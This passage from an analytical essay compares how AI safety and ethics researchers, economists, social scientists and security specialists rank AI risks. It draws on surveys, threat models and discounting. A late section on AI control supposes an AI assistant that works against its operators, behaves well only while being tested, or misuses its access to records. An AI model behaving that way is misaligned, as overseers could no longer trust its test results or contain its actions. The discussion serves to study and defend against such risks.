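That comparison probably overstates the separation, because an author's label comes from papers she shares with her co-authors. Suppose two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together. Half of each person's record is then identical, so they will tend to get the same label even if neither cared about the other's field. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, which removes this built-in similarity, so a fair benchmark would be above 51%.

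Roytburg and Miller also do not explain how they labeled the half of authors who have used both ethics and safety terms. An author who has used only safety terms cannot have written a paper with one who has used only ethics terms, because the terms in a joint paper count for both authors. Every co-authorship between the fields must therefore include someone who has used both. The published percentages fit a count with just two groups, so Roytburg and Miller presumably put each mixed author in the field whose terms she used more. A researcher who divides her work 60 to 40 between the fields would then count fully as a member of one.

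Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the fields depend on a few people. They found that 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains from safety researchers to ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. When they randomly shuffled the field labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from how co-authorship works in general, since a few prolific people, such as the heads of large laboratories, connect almost everyone.

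The fields are not especially far apart either. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. People seem to prefer co-authors from their own field, but the network has not split in two.

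### From topics to priorities

A field's research topics may not fully reflect what its members consider important. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) coded the 224 papers that FAccT published from 2018 to 2021 and found that 69% were about fairness. They also asked people who had written, reviewed or organized for the conference which other values it should address. The answers included safety, harm prevention, privacy and sustainability.

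So some members wanted work on subjects that the conference seldom published. Their answers do not show that they ranked safety above fairness, because they were asked only what was missing. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted took part in the survey, and 36 answered this question. Those who replied may well have been the ones dissatisfied with the conference.

Researchers may have focused on fairness partly because the data were easy to get. Laufer and colleagues identified 75 papers that used existing datasets. Almost a fifth of them used Adult Income, and nearly as many used COMPAS, which contains risk scores for criminal defendants. Both datasets are public. Only 23 papers in the whole collection used original real-world data. A doctoral student can test a new fairness measure on COMPAS within weeks, but studying how warehouse software treats workers may take months of negotiation with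 a company that has little reason to cooperate.

Training also limits what people can study. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants who change discipline are at a disadvantage in doctoral admissions, even before they have a career or reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three-quarters of that disadvantage. Those who change discipline and are admitted are less likely to graduate than other students. A sociologist who comes to believe that self-improving AI is the greatest danger would therefore have good reason to keep publishing in sociology.

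Researchers also change topics without changing their minds about what matters. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues had trouble getting funding as tensions between the countries grew, and tended to move to new subjects. It is unlikely that so many independently decided their old subjects were less important. Similar pressures may affect AI researchers, whose funding is a separate part of the dispute.

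Publication counts still have some value, but a topic's absence is stronger evidence of what researchers think they should study when they could easily have studied it. For example, few safety papers address recourse, which involves working out what a rejected loan applicant would have to change to be approved. This is partly a mathematical problem, and many safety researchers have the skills to solve it, so the small number of papers suggests that they consider it less urgent or somebody else's job. The absence of self-improving agents from ethics papers is weaker evidence, because a researcher trained in law or sociology would have had little to observe or measure during most of the years the papers cover.

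Even the recourse example depends on how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers. If a safety researcher wrote about loan applicants, FAccT would be an obvious place to publish, and her work would then count as an ethics paper.

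## How economists and other social scientists rank AI risks

Neither paper count covers many economists, who mostly publish in their own journals. Before asking how bad a harm would be, economists ask why the people who cause it don't already have a reason to prevent it. If the harm would fall entirely on them, they should prevent it themselves. When some of it would fall on others, there is a market failure, and possibly a case for government intervention.

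Suppose an AI company could delay a release by six months to test its model. The delay would cost the company $1 billion in profit and prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but only $100 million of that harm would fall on the company. The company probably won't wait, even though society would be better off if it did. Economists call the other $4.9 billion an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. An economist would usually explain a race between AI firms this way. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calls the externalities of AI companies' actions huge and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

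An economist then estimates the size of the harm against a baseline of what would have happened without AI. This can be hard even when the harm seems visible. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, and in an August 2026 update they put the gap at 19%. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* notes that Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark that was unrelated to whether firms had adopted generative AI. Something else, such as weaker demand, may explain part of the decline.

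The last step is to compare costs and benefits at the margin, as in the choice between hospital software and pandemic defenses. Spending to reduce a risk should continue until the next dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, so economists seldom recommend reducing a risk to zero.

### What the method captures and what it misses

Job loss is the AI risk that people most associate with economists, but it isn't a market failure in itself. If software does payroll more cheaply than a clerk, the clerk loses and the firm's customers gain, perhaps by more than she loses. Economists see a market failure when, for example, the clerk couldn't insure herself against losing her occupation, or when taxes distort the firm's decision. Abbott and Bogenschneider argue that existing tax systems do this, because firms can deduct the cost of machines while governments tax labor. A machine can then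 be cheaper for the firm even if it costs society more than the worker it replaces.

Market power fits the method well, since a dominant company can charge more and offer less. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI favors "superstar" firms and concentrates profits in the richest countries, which would make it harder for poorer countries to catch up. Inequality fits the method less well, because a market can work perfectly and still leave most of the gains with a few owners. An economist who objects to that outcome needs a view about how much a dollar matters to different people.

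Discrimination can be harder still to express in these terms. Suppose a bank lends less to people from a poor district because more of them default on average. This may be profitable and even reduce total losses, so an economist who only adds up costs and benefits could find little wrong with it. But a reliable applicant from that district has still lost a loan because her neighbors defaulted.

The method also works poorly for unprecedented events, for which economists have to rely on models or people's judgment. The present value of a harm far in the future depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a later loss counts than an immediate one.

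### Forecasts for 2030 and 2050

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on what economists expect. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average.

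Participants first estimated the probability of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

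They then forecast economic outcomes, both overall and on the assumption that the rapid scenario had come true. These are the median forecasts for 2050:

| Outcome in 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual GDP growth, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labor force, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
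| Adults in the labor force, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, overall | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, rapid scenario | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

For comparison, growth has recently averaged 2.4%, 62.6% of adults were in the labor force in early 2025, and the richest 10% of households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023.

In the rapid scenario, machines would outperform people at most tasks, yet the economists forecast growth below the 4.1% average of 1951 to 1973. In their written reasons, they most often mentioned slow adoption. Electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and the economists expected AI to take time too. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

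Even so, the job losses would be large. Economists expected 59.2% of adults to be in the labor force in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 55.0% if it is rapid. Among about 270 million adults, that difference of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. The middle forecast for rapid progress is also very uncertain. According to the researchers' summary of the study, economists' 80% range ran from 45.5% to 61%.

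In the rapid scenario, AI experts expected more growth than economists did, but worse results for workers. They forecast that labor's share of output would fall from 55% to 40% by 2050, while economists forecast a fall to 45%. The AI experts also expected higher unemployment (8% against 6%) and a lower median household income ($95,000 against $100,000).

These numbers come from a small and self-selected group. About 3% of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited completed the survey. Only two of the final 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The sample was also younger and more European than the people invited. Karger and colleagues found that reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed little. They note that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts toward past values.

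The forecasts also can't show how economists would rank existential risk. The survey recorded the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each person's expectations for growth, and someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of extinction could give nearly the same three numbers as someone who thinks there is no chance. Some economists mentioned existential risk in their written reasons, along with unrest and war, as something that could reduce GDP.

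In an earlier poll by the Clark Center, which regularly surveys leading American economists, most of the panel agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much.

### Retraining, basic income and faster AI

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation, 62.3% supported more generous unemployment insurance, and 37.4% supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month. Only 13.7% wanted the government to guarantee everyone a job. Among the public, 47.9% supported the basic income and 57.1% supported the job guarantee. Economists expected the job guarantee to raise labor force participation more than any of the other policies, so they must oppose it for another reason, such as its cost or the quality of the jobs.

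Economists prefer retraining because they define the problem as displaced workers being unable to move easily to new work. On that view, the government should help them move, and guaranteeing everyone a job is an expensive way to do it. The public may care more about security or be less confident that new jobs will appear. The two groups' forecasts for growth and employment were too similar to explain why they prefer different policies.

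Another option was a "Manhattan Project" that would spend about $120 billion a year to speed up AI research. The paper's text puts economists' support at 55.8%, but its chart appears to show 34.6% for economists and 55.8% for AI experts, so the text may give the AI experts' figure by mistake. Many safety researchers would regard such a project as a risk, though an economist thinking about growth could see it as a remedy. None of the six policies was mainly about preventing catastrophes, discrimination or cyberattacks.

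### What the forecasters disagree about

Forecasters can disagree about AI's effect on the economy because they disagree about how fast AI will advance, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement is mainly about speed. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, into four parts.

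Two invented forecasters illustrate the method. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Both are also unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise.

The calculation starts from the law of total variance, where Y is growth and R is the scenario:

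Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

The first term is the average spread within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' averages. On average, A and B give the rapid scenario a 25% chance. Their pooled forecast for it is 7.6%, because A considers it four times as likely as B does and so counts four times as much. Their pooled forecast otherwise is 2.24%. The spread between scenarios is therefore:

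0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² ≈ 5.39

The spread within scenarios adds 0.66, for a total of 6.05, so differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variance. The same law then divides each term again, into the doubt that each forecaster has and the disagreement between forecasters. This gives the first column below, and the other two show the results for the real economists:

| Source of the spread | Invented example | Growth, 2030 | Labor force, 2050 |
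|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the outcome in a given scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Doubt about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A and B disagree mostly about how fast AI will advance. That disagreement accounts for 11% of the variance, compared with 3.1% for disagreement about AI's effects. Among the economists, about 98% of the disagreement is about what capable AI would do to the economy, which accounts for 16.1% of the variance in growth forecasts, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about speed. The pattern was the same among AI experts. Most of the spread, however, comes from the uncertainty that individual forecasters expressed in their own answers.

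Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expected rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point, so a 13-point difference in its probability changes expected growth by roughly 0.13 points. The same difference could matter far more to somebody who thinks rapid progress could lead to human extinction.

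The method has weaknesses. Two people may imagine different AI systems when they read the rapid scenario, and the calculation then counts their disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides any disagreement about how likely each one is. This probably matters little for growth, since economists' median forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points.

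A second panel of experts, surveyed in February 2026, gives the conclusion some support. Its median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, twice as high as in the main study, yet both groups of economists forecast growth of 2.5% for 2030. Karger and colleagues also found that differences between economists, AI experts and superforecasters were small compared with differences within each group, so a person's field is a poor guide to their forecast, at least for growth and jobs.

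Climate experts, too, have disagreed about the effects of the same scenario. For *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), William Nordhaus asked 19 experts how much economic damage fixed amounts of warming would cause. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists. Nordhaus, an economist, had argued that climate hardly affects most of what rich countries produce, whereas an ecologist may think that an economy can't be separated from the natural systems it depends on. In AI the measured gap is much smaller, with 5.3% growth against 3.5% at its widest. But the AI experts in that comparison worked in industry and policy, and a group of safety researchers might have differed more.

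### Acemoglu on the harms of ordinary AI

Economists also disagree about which harms deserve attention. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it could take over are low in value or hard to automate reliably. Anton Korinek, by contrast, has modeled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

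Acemoglu has low expectations of AI but still worries about its effects. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he predicts that it will widen the gap between income from capital and income from labor. He also argues that some of the new tasks AI creates may have negative social value, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. Because companies would pay for that work, it would raise GDP, and an economist who looked only at growth would count it as a benefit even though it would leave the people being manipulated worse off.

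In an earlier essay, *Harms of AI* (2021), Acemoglu argued that unregulated AI could damage competition, privacy and consumer choice, lower wages through excessive automation, and degrade the political debate on which democracy depends. Many of these harms would be familiar to ethics researchers. He acknowledged no conclusive evidence that they were imminent or large, but thought it useful to understand them before they had fully developed. Safety researchers make much the same argument about loss of control.

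### Jones on the price of survival

Charles Jones applies standard economics to human extinction. Gilson (2026) reports that he considers two disasters, one in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills everyone and another in which a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. This figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. Jones applies the same value to a 1% chance that AI kills everyone:

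0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year of US output, which is about $85,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% to 6% of GDP.

This is the value of removing the risk completely, which may be impossible at any price. In Jones's main case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even so, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

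Jones also works out when to spend nothing. He values the lives at stake in the removable half of the risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP. Multiplying this by the effectiveness of spending (0.5) and the number of years (10) gives the approximate benefit of the first dollar:

0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

The first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety, so it is worth spending. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would buy only 30 cents' worth, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. Spending nothing would also be best if spending were a fifth as effective.

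Because nobody knows these values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, such as 0% to 2% for the risk, so the 65% figure is not the probability that large spending is right.

The calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to distant generations. An economist can therefore rank extinction highly for the same reason she supports safer roads. But economics supplies only the value of the lives, so for evidence that the risk is serious, Jones points to a survey of AI researchers and then assumes a lower probability than their median. A skeptic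 who thinks the true probability is 0.1%, or that nobody knows how to spend the money usefully, can accept his economics and still reject his conclusion.

In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for growth of 10% a year. Growth alone justifies less risk as people get richer, because they gain less from additional consumption and value their lives more. But Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also saves lives by curing diseases. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends his model, weakens this case by allowing for growth without advanced AI and for a pause to work on safety. People have less reason to accept the risk now if they can have most of the benefits later and more safely.

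### Political scientists, sociologists and psychologists

The priorities of other social scientists are less clear. Research agendas and official statements are weaker evidence than surveys, because they show only what a few people think their discipline should work on.

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), an influential work in political science, lists job displacement and inequality among the risks of AI, but it gives much more space than most economists do to risks involving power: stronger totalitarian governments, sudden shifts in national power, and a race in which countries or companies sacrifice safety. An economist would treat the race as an externality and might suggest a tax, while a political scientist would point out that no government can tax its rivals, so the countries would need an agreement that each could verify.

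In *Toward a Sociology of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Kelly Joyce and colleagues call for sociological research on inequality and structural change. Ethics researchers, many of whom are sociologists, have a similar agenda. Economists study inequality too, but usually as a gap in income or wealth. Sociologists are more likely to ask how institutions sort people by race, gender and class, and how an AI system trained on those institutions' records repeats the sorting.

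Psychologists tend to start with harm to individual users. In 2025 the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents that covered harmful content, privacy and young people's relationships with chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. Such harms are hard to find in economic data. A teenager's evenings with a free chatbot add almost nothing to GDP, and forecasts of growth or employment don't measure whether they make her lonelier.

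## How security specialists rank AI risks

Nobody intends most of the harms that economists and psychologists study. Security specialists start with someone who does intend harm, and they rank risks by what that person could gain and how cheaply. Their main tool is the threat model. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI assistant that books appointments and can look up patients' records. A specialist would work through eight steps:

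| Step | Question | Possible answer for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What is worth protecting? | Patients' records and a working booking system |
| Attacker | Who might go after it? | A criminal gang |
| Motive | What do they want? | Money |
| Capability | What can they do? | They use tools that others wrote and have no experts of their own |
| Access | What can they reach? | Anything the hospital connects to the internet |
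| Weak point | What would help them? | The assistant can open every record, although it needs only one at a time |
| Consequence | What happens if they succeed? | Private records leak and the hospital cancels operations |
| Defense | What would stop them or limit the damage? | Let the assistant open only the record of the patient it is booking |

Security specialists traditionally consider three properties when listing assets, and Qi and colleagues apply these to AI. Confidentiality means only authorized people can see the data. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the data or the system, and availability means the system works when people need it.

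The specialist ranks the possible attacks from the gang's point of view. In the invented figures below, the expected gain is the payoff multiplied by the chance of success.

| Attack | Expected gain | Cost without AI | Profit without AI | Cost with AI | Profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing records to sell | $120,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 | $118,000 |
| Shutting down the hospital for ransom | $200,000 | $300,000 | −$100,000 | $30,000 | $170,000 |
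| Falsifying prescriptions | $0 | $300,000 | −$300,000 | $30,000 | −$30,000 |

Suppose a criminal gang is choosing how to attack a hospital, and without AI only stealing records would be profitable. If AI tools cut the gang's costs by nine-tenths, ransom becomes the most profitable attack, even though the gang's skills and the hospital's defenses haven't changed. A security specialist might rank falsifying prescriptions last because it is unprofitable with or without AI, even though it could kill patients. But a hostile government might value the chaos, so falsifying prescriptions could rank first in a threat model where that government is the attacker.

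The specialist also has to weigh what the hospital would lose. But an attack that costs more than it brings in is unlikely to happen, so the ranking depends largely on the attacker's gains and costs.

### When someone looks for the failure

The company that sells the assistant might report that a certain flaw appears once in 10,000 uses. A patient who uses the assistant once has a 0.01% chance of meeting it. An attacker can keep trying, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of finding the flaw at least once in n attempts is:

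1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If a system fails on average once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 independent attempts is about 99.995%, and about 6,900 attempts give an even chance. The average failure rate is correct, but it describes use by people who aren't looking for the flaw.

Attempts are independent when the result of one doesn't affect the chance of success on the next, and in practice this seldom holds exactly. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same request, repeating one request 100,000 times is no better than making it once. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts than the formula gives. The hospital can block an account after 100 attempts, which lowers the chance of any attempt succeeding to about 1% if the attacker can't get another account.

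Attackers also choose their victims. An accidental failure affects whoever happens to be using the assistant, and it may only show them the wrong appointment time. An attacker can ignore harmless failures and keep searching for one that reveals a politician's medical history.

Qi and colleagues describe the two approaches as different mathematical problems. Let L(θ, x) be the loss when a system θ receives an input x. Work on accidents usually tries to minimize the average loss over the inputs D that ordinary people send:

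min over θ of E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from D

Work on attacks tries to minimize the largest loss that an attacker could cause by choosing from a set of inputs A:

min over θ of max L(θ, x), with x in A

A safeguard can work well in ordinary use but fail against an attacker. A watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text or images as AI-generated, helps people recognize such material when nobody is trying to hide its origin, but a determined person may be able to remove it. A safety researcher could reasonably call the watermark useful, while a security specialist could call it broken.

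Qi and colleagues cite research in which training a model to withstand attacks made it less accurate for ordinary users. A hospital might then have to choose between an assistant that makes more everyday mistakes and one that is easier to attack. Qi and colleagues also warn that people who think only about determined attackers may neglect cheap safeguards that would prevent many accidents.

### Why safety and security developed separately

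The separation between safety and security is older than AI. In nuclear treaties, negotiators treated accidents as a safety issue and sabotage or theft as a security issue. Qi and colleagues explain that the United States found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques with other countries, because explaining how it secured its nuclear sites could reveal their weaknesses. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas, which made it harder to agree on what the talks covered.

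Research funding for AI was divided similarly. A US National Science Foundation program funded work on safe learning systems but excluded research on securing them against adversaries. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran a separate program for that.

People who focus only on safety can overlook attackers. US regulators already required medical device makers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 they had to issue separate guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cyberattacks. Qi and colleagues feared a similar gap in AI. In Meta's 2023 technical report on one of its Llama models, they found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses referred to attacks on the model.

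Since their paper came out in 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute has become the AI Security Institute (AISI). But safety researchers and security specialists still ask different questions about the same system. If managers told the hospital's assistant to shorten waiting lists, it might do so by removing patients who still need treatment. A safety researcher would worry about this even if everyone involved meant well, while a security specialist might miss it because nobody attacked anything.

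An ethics researcher would ask who is exposed. A leaked address is a nuisance for most patients, but it could be deadly for a woman hiding from a violent former partner. A threat model that counts 50,000 stolen records as 50,000 equal losses leaves out that difference, as well as the fact that only some patients could have chosen another hospital.

### What cyber agencies put first

National cyber agencies rank threats much as the hospital's specialist does. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that the most important development would probably be the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws. It expected only highly capable governments to benefit fully in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial or freely available models. It also expected organizations to create new targets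 by connecting AI systems to their data and equipment.

In November 2026 the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, told Britain to expect an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He named China as the greatest concern because it probably had the intent and was best placed to use AI in this way. These reasons match the motive and capability steps of a threat model. China has repeatedly denied similar accusations. In an earlier lecture, Horne attributed about three-quarters of recent infrastructure incidents to governments, according to RUSI's summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). Many of the attackers he worries about are therefore less interested in profit than the gang in the example.

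The NCSC does not expect AI to produce new kinds of attack. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, and 337 of them needed its support. AI did not make a new class of attack possible in any of the real attacks where the agency saw attackers using it, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), a trade association's summary. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

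AI-assisted attacks rose markedly from September 2026, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that these too exploited old weaknesses. The agency found that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. In the hospital example, cheaper attacks were likewise enough to reorder the list. However, incident reports can't rule out new kinds of attack, because defenders can only report attacks they recognize, and they may be slower to recognize unfamiliar ones.

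The agency has also had to forecast a fast-changing technology. In 2025 its analysts thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. In late 2026 AISI tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

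AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team, so the 2025 forecast could still be right. But Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. If so, unskilled attackers who can get hold of such a model may soon threaten most organizations.

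These rankings cover only threats within cybersecurity. The 2025 assessment leaves out even influence operations, such as propaganda campaigns, so it doesn't show whether its analysts would rank cyberattacks above discrimination or loss of control. The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues compared different kinds of risk and also ranked weapons and cyberattacks highly, but its members came from several fields.

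### Harm without an attacker

Critics can object that threat models neglect slow, unintended and structural harm. For example, a welfare office's software might wrongly reject 2% of claims, mostly from people who move often and have incomplete records. Over ten years, these rejections could push thousands of families into debt. A specialist who starts by looking for an attacker may never identify this risk, because the software works as its designers planned and nobody tampers with it.

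Security specialists can argue that nobody can defend against a risk without knowing a plausible path from cause to harm. A hospital told that AI may "erode trust in medicine" doesn't know what to buy, change or switch off. If it's told that its AI assistant can open every record, it can fix the problem this week. Asking for a plausible path also keeps the list of risks manageable by excluding disasters that are merely imaginable.

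This answer works better as a rule for choosing defenses than as a way to rank risks. A risk can be serious before anyone knows how to reduce it, and the right response may be research to find the path. A path also doesn't need an attacker. At the welfare office, incomplete records lead to rejected claims, which lead to debt. Khlaaf's grid, which rates biased output by severity and likelihood, can cover a case like this.

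Security specialists themselves sometimes recommend defenses without a known attack path. For example, Haigh advises keeping tested backups and being able to isolate compromised systems, both of which help regardless of how an attacker got in.

The agencies do consider some structural harms. The NCSC's 2025 assessment warns that developers racing to release a product may neglect security, which an economist would call an externality. According to techUK, the agency also expects well-funded organizations to gain most from AI defenses, while those with old technology and little money become more attractive targets. An ethics researcher would ask who depends on those vulnerable organizations. If the organizations include clinics in poor districts, the same patients could face both biased software and stolen records.

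### When the AI system is the possible attacker

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled a cyberattack on the government's welfare department. IBTimes UK reports that he cited the attack in arguing that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The government had not disclosed who was responsible. If a person directed the tools, human control contributed to the attack, and a safeguard against runaway AI would not have helped.

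Some safety researchers treat the AI system itself as the attacker. In this approach, called AI control, they assume a model may be working against its operators and check whether the safeguards would still hold. In 2024 Qi and colleagues listed loss of control among safety problems and called such risks "speculative and futuristic".

If the attacker were the hospital's own AI assistant, it wouldn't have to break in. Like a dishonest employee, it would already have access to the records. Its motive is much harder to estimate than a criminal's, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter it. Without a known motive, the specialist can't rank attacks by profit and has to ask how much damage the assistant could do with its abilities and permissions.

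Tests also become harder to interpret. A model that could tell it was being tested might behave well until the test was over. Copies of a model share the same training, so if one copy gets past a safeguard in some situation, the others probably would too. A hundred thousand successful test runs would then provide little reassurance about a situation the testers left out.

Companies limit what employees can access without suspecting each of them of theft, and security specialists can likewise restrict an AI model without evidence that it is hostile. A skeptic could object that assuming hostility removes the need to show a plausible path to harm and makes every capable system a top risk. But letting an AI assistant open only one record at a time would limit the damage from a hostile model, a criminal who took control of the assistant, or a simple programming error, so people who disagree about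 which of these is most likely can still agree on the safeguard.

Security specialists may disagree about some uses of AI for defense. The NCSC's Project DROMOS uses advanced AI to look for weaknesses in government software, and its pilot found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Finding those weaknesses first is a clear advantage if all the attackers are people. But a model that could itself become an attacker would already have a list of places to attack, so officials would need to restrict what it can do until the repairs are finished.

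## Rare catastrophes, frequent harms and the time horizon

Fields may also rank risks differently because they weigh a harm that happens every year differently from a disaster that may never happen. An invented example shows what the comparison depends on. Harm F (for frequent) costs $2 billion every year. Harm R (for rare) kills a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at the $10 million per life that US agencies use. If p is the probability of R in a given year, R has the larger expected loss when:

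p × $10,000 billion > $2 billion, so p > 0.02%

Now suppose R can't happen in the first ten years, perhaps because the technology behind it doesn't exist yet. From year 11, R has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Over five years, F costs $10 billion and R costs nothing. Over 30 years, F costs $60 billion and R has an expected cost of $200 billion. R has the larger expected total at any horizon of 13 years or more.

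Real rankings also change with the time horizon. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), over 1,300 leaders and experts rated the severity of global risks. They ranked adverse outcomes of AI 30th over two years and 5th over ten, while inequality ranked 7th over both. The Forum suggests that respondents saw AI risks as fairly distant, or as part of other risks such as war and misinformation.

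But the horizon can't be the whole explanation, because AI ranked 8th even for 2026. That ranking came from a different question, in which respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year, and 4% chose AI. A small, very worried group can raise a risk's rank more when everyone picks one item than when a severity score combines everyone's ratings.

### Discounting

At a discount rate r, economists divide a loss in year t by (1 + r)ᵗ to get its present value. Over 30 years, in billions of dollars, the two harms come to:

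F = Σ 2 / (1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 1 to 30

R = Σ 10 / (1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 11 to 30

| Discount rate | F | R | Where governments use or consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60 billion | $200 billion | |
| 1.5% | $48 billion | $148 billion | UK health projects |
| 3% | $39 billion | $111 billion | Lower US rate; recommended for most UK projects |
| 7% | $25 billion | $54 billion | Higher US rate |
| 20% | $10 billion | $8 billion | |

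The two harms are equal at a rate of about 17%, where (1 + r)¹⁰ ≈ 4.83. Counting both harms forever instead of for 30 years would raise that rate only to 17.5%. The highest official rate in the table is 7%. The Biden administration had replaced the two US rates with a single rate of 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, but the Trump administration brought the two rates back in 2025.

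Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the British Treasury, explain how the UK arrived at its current rate:

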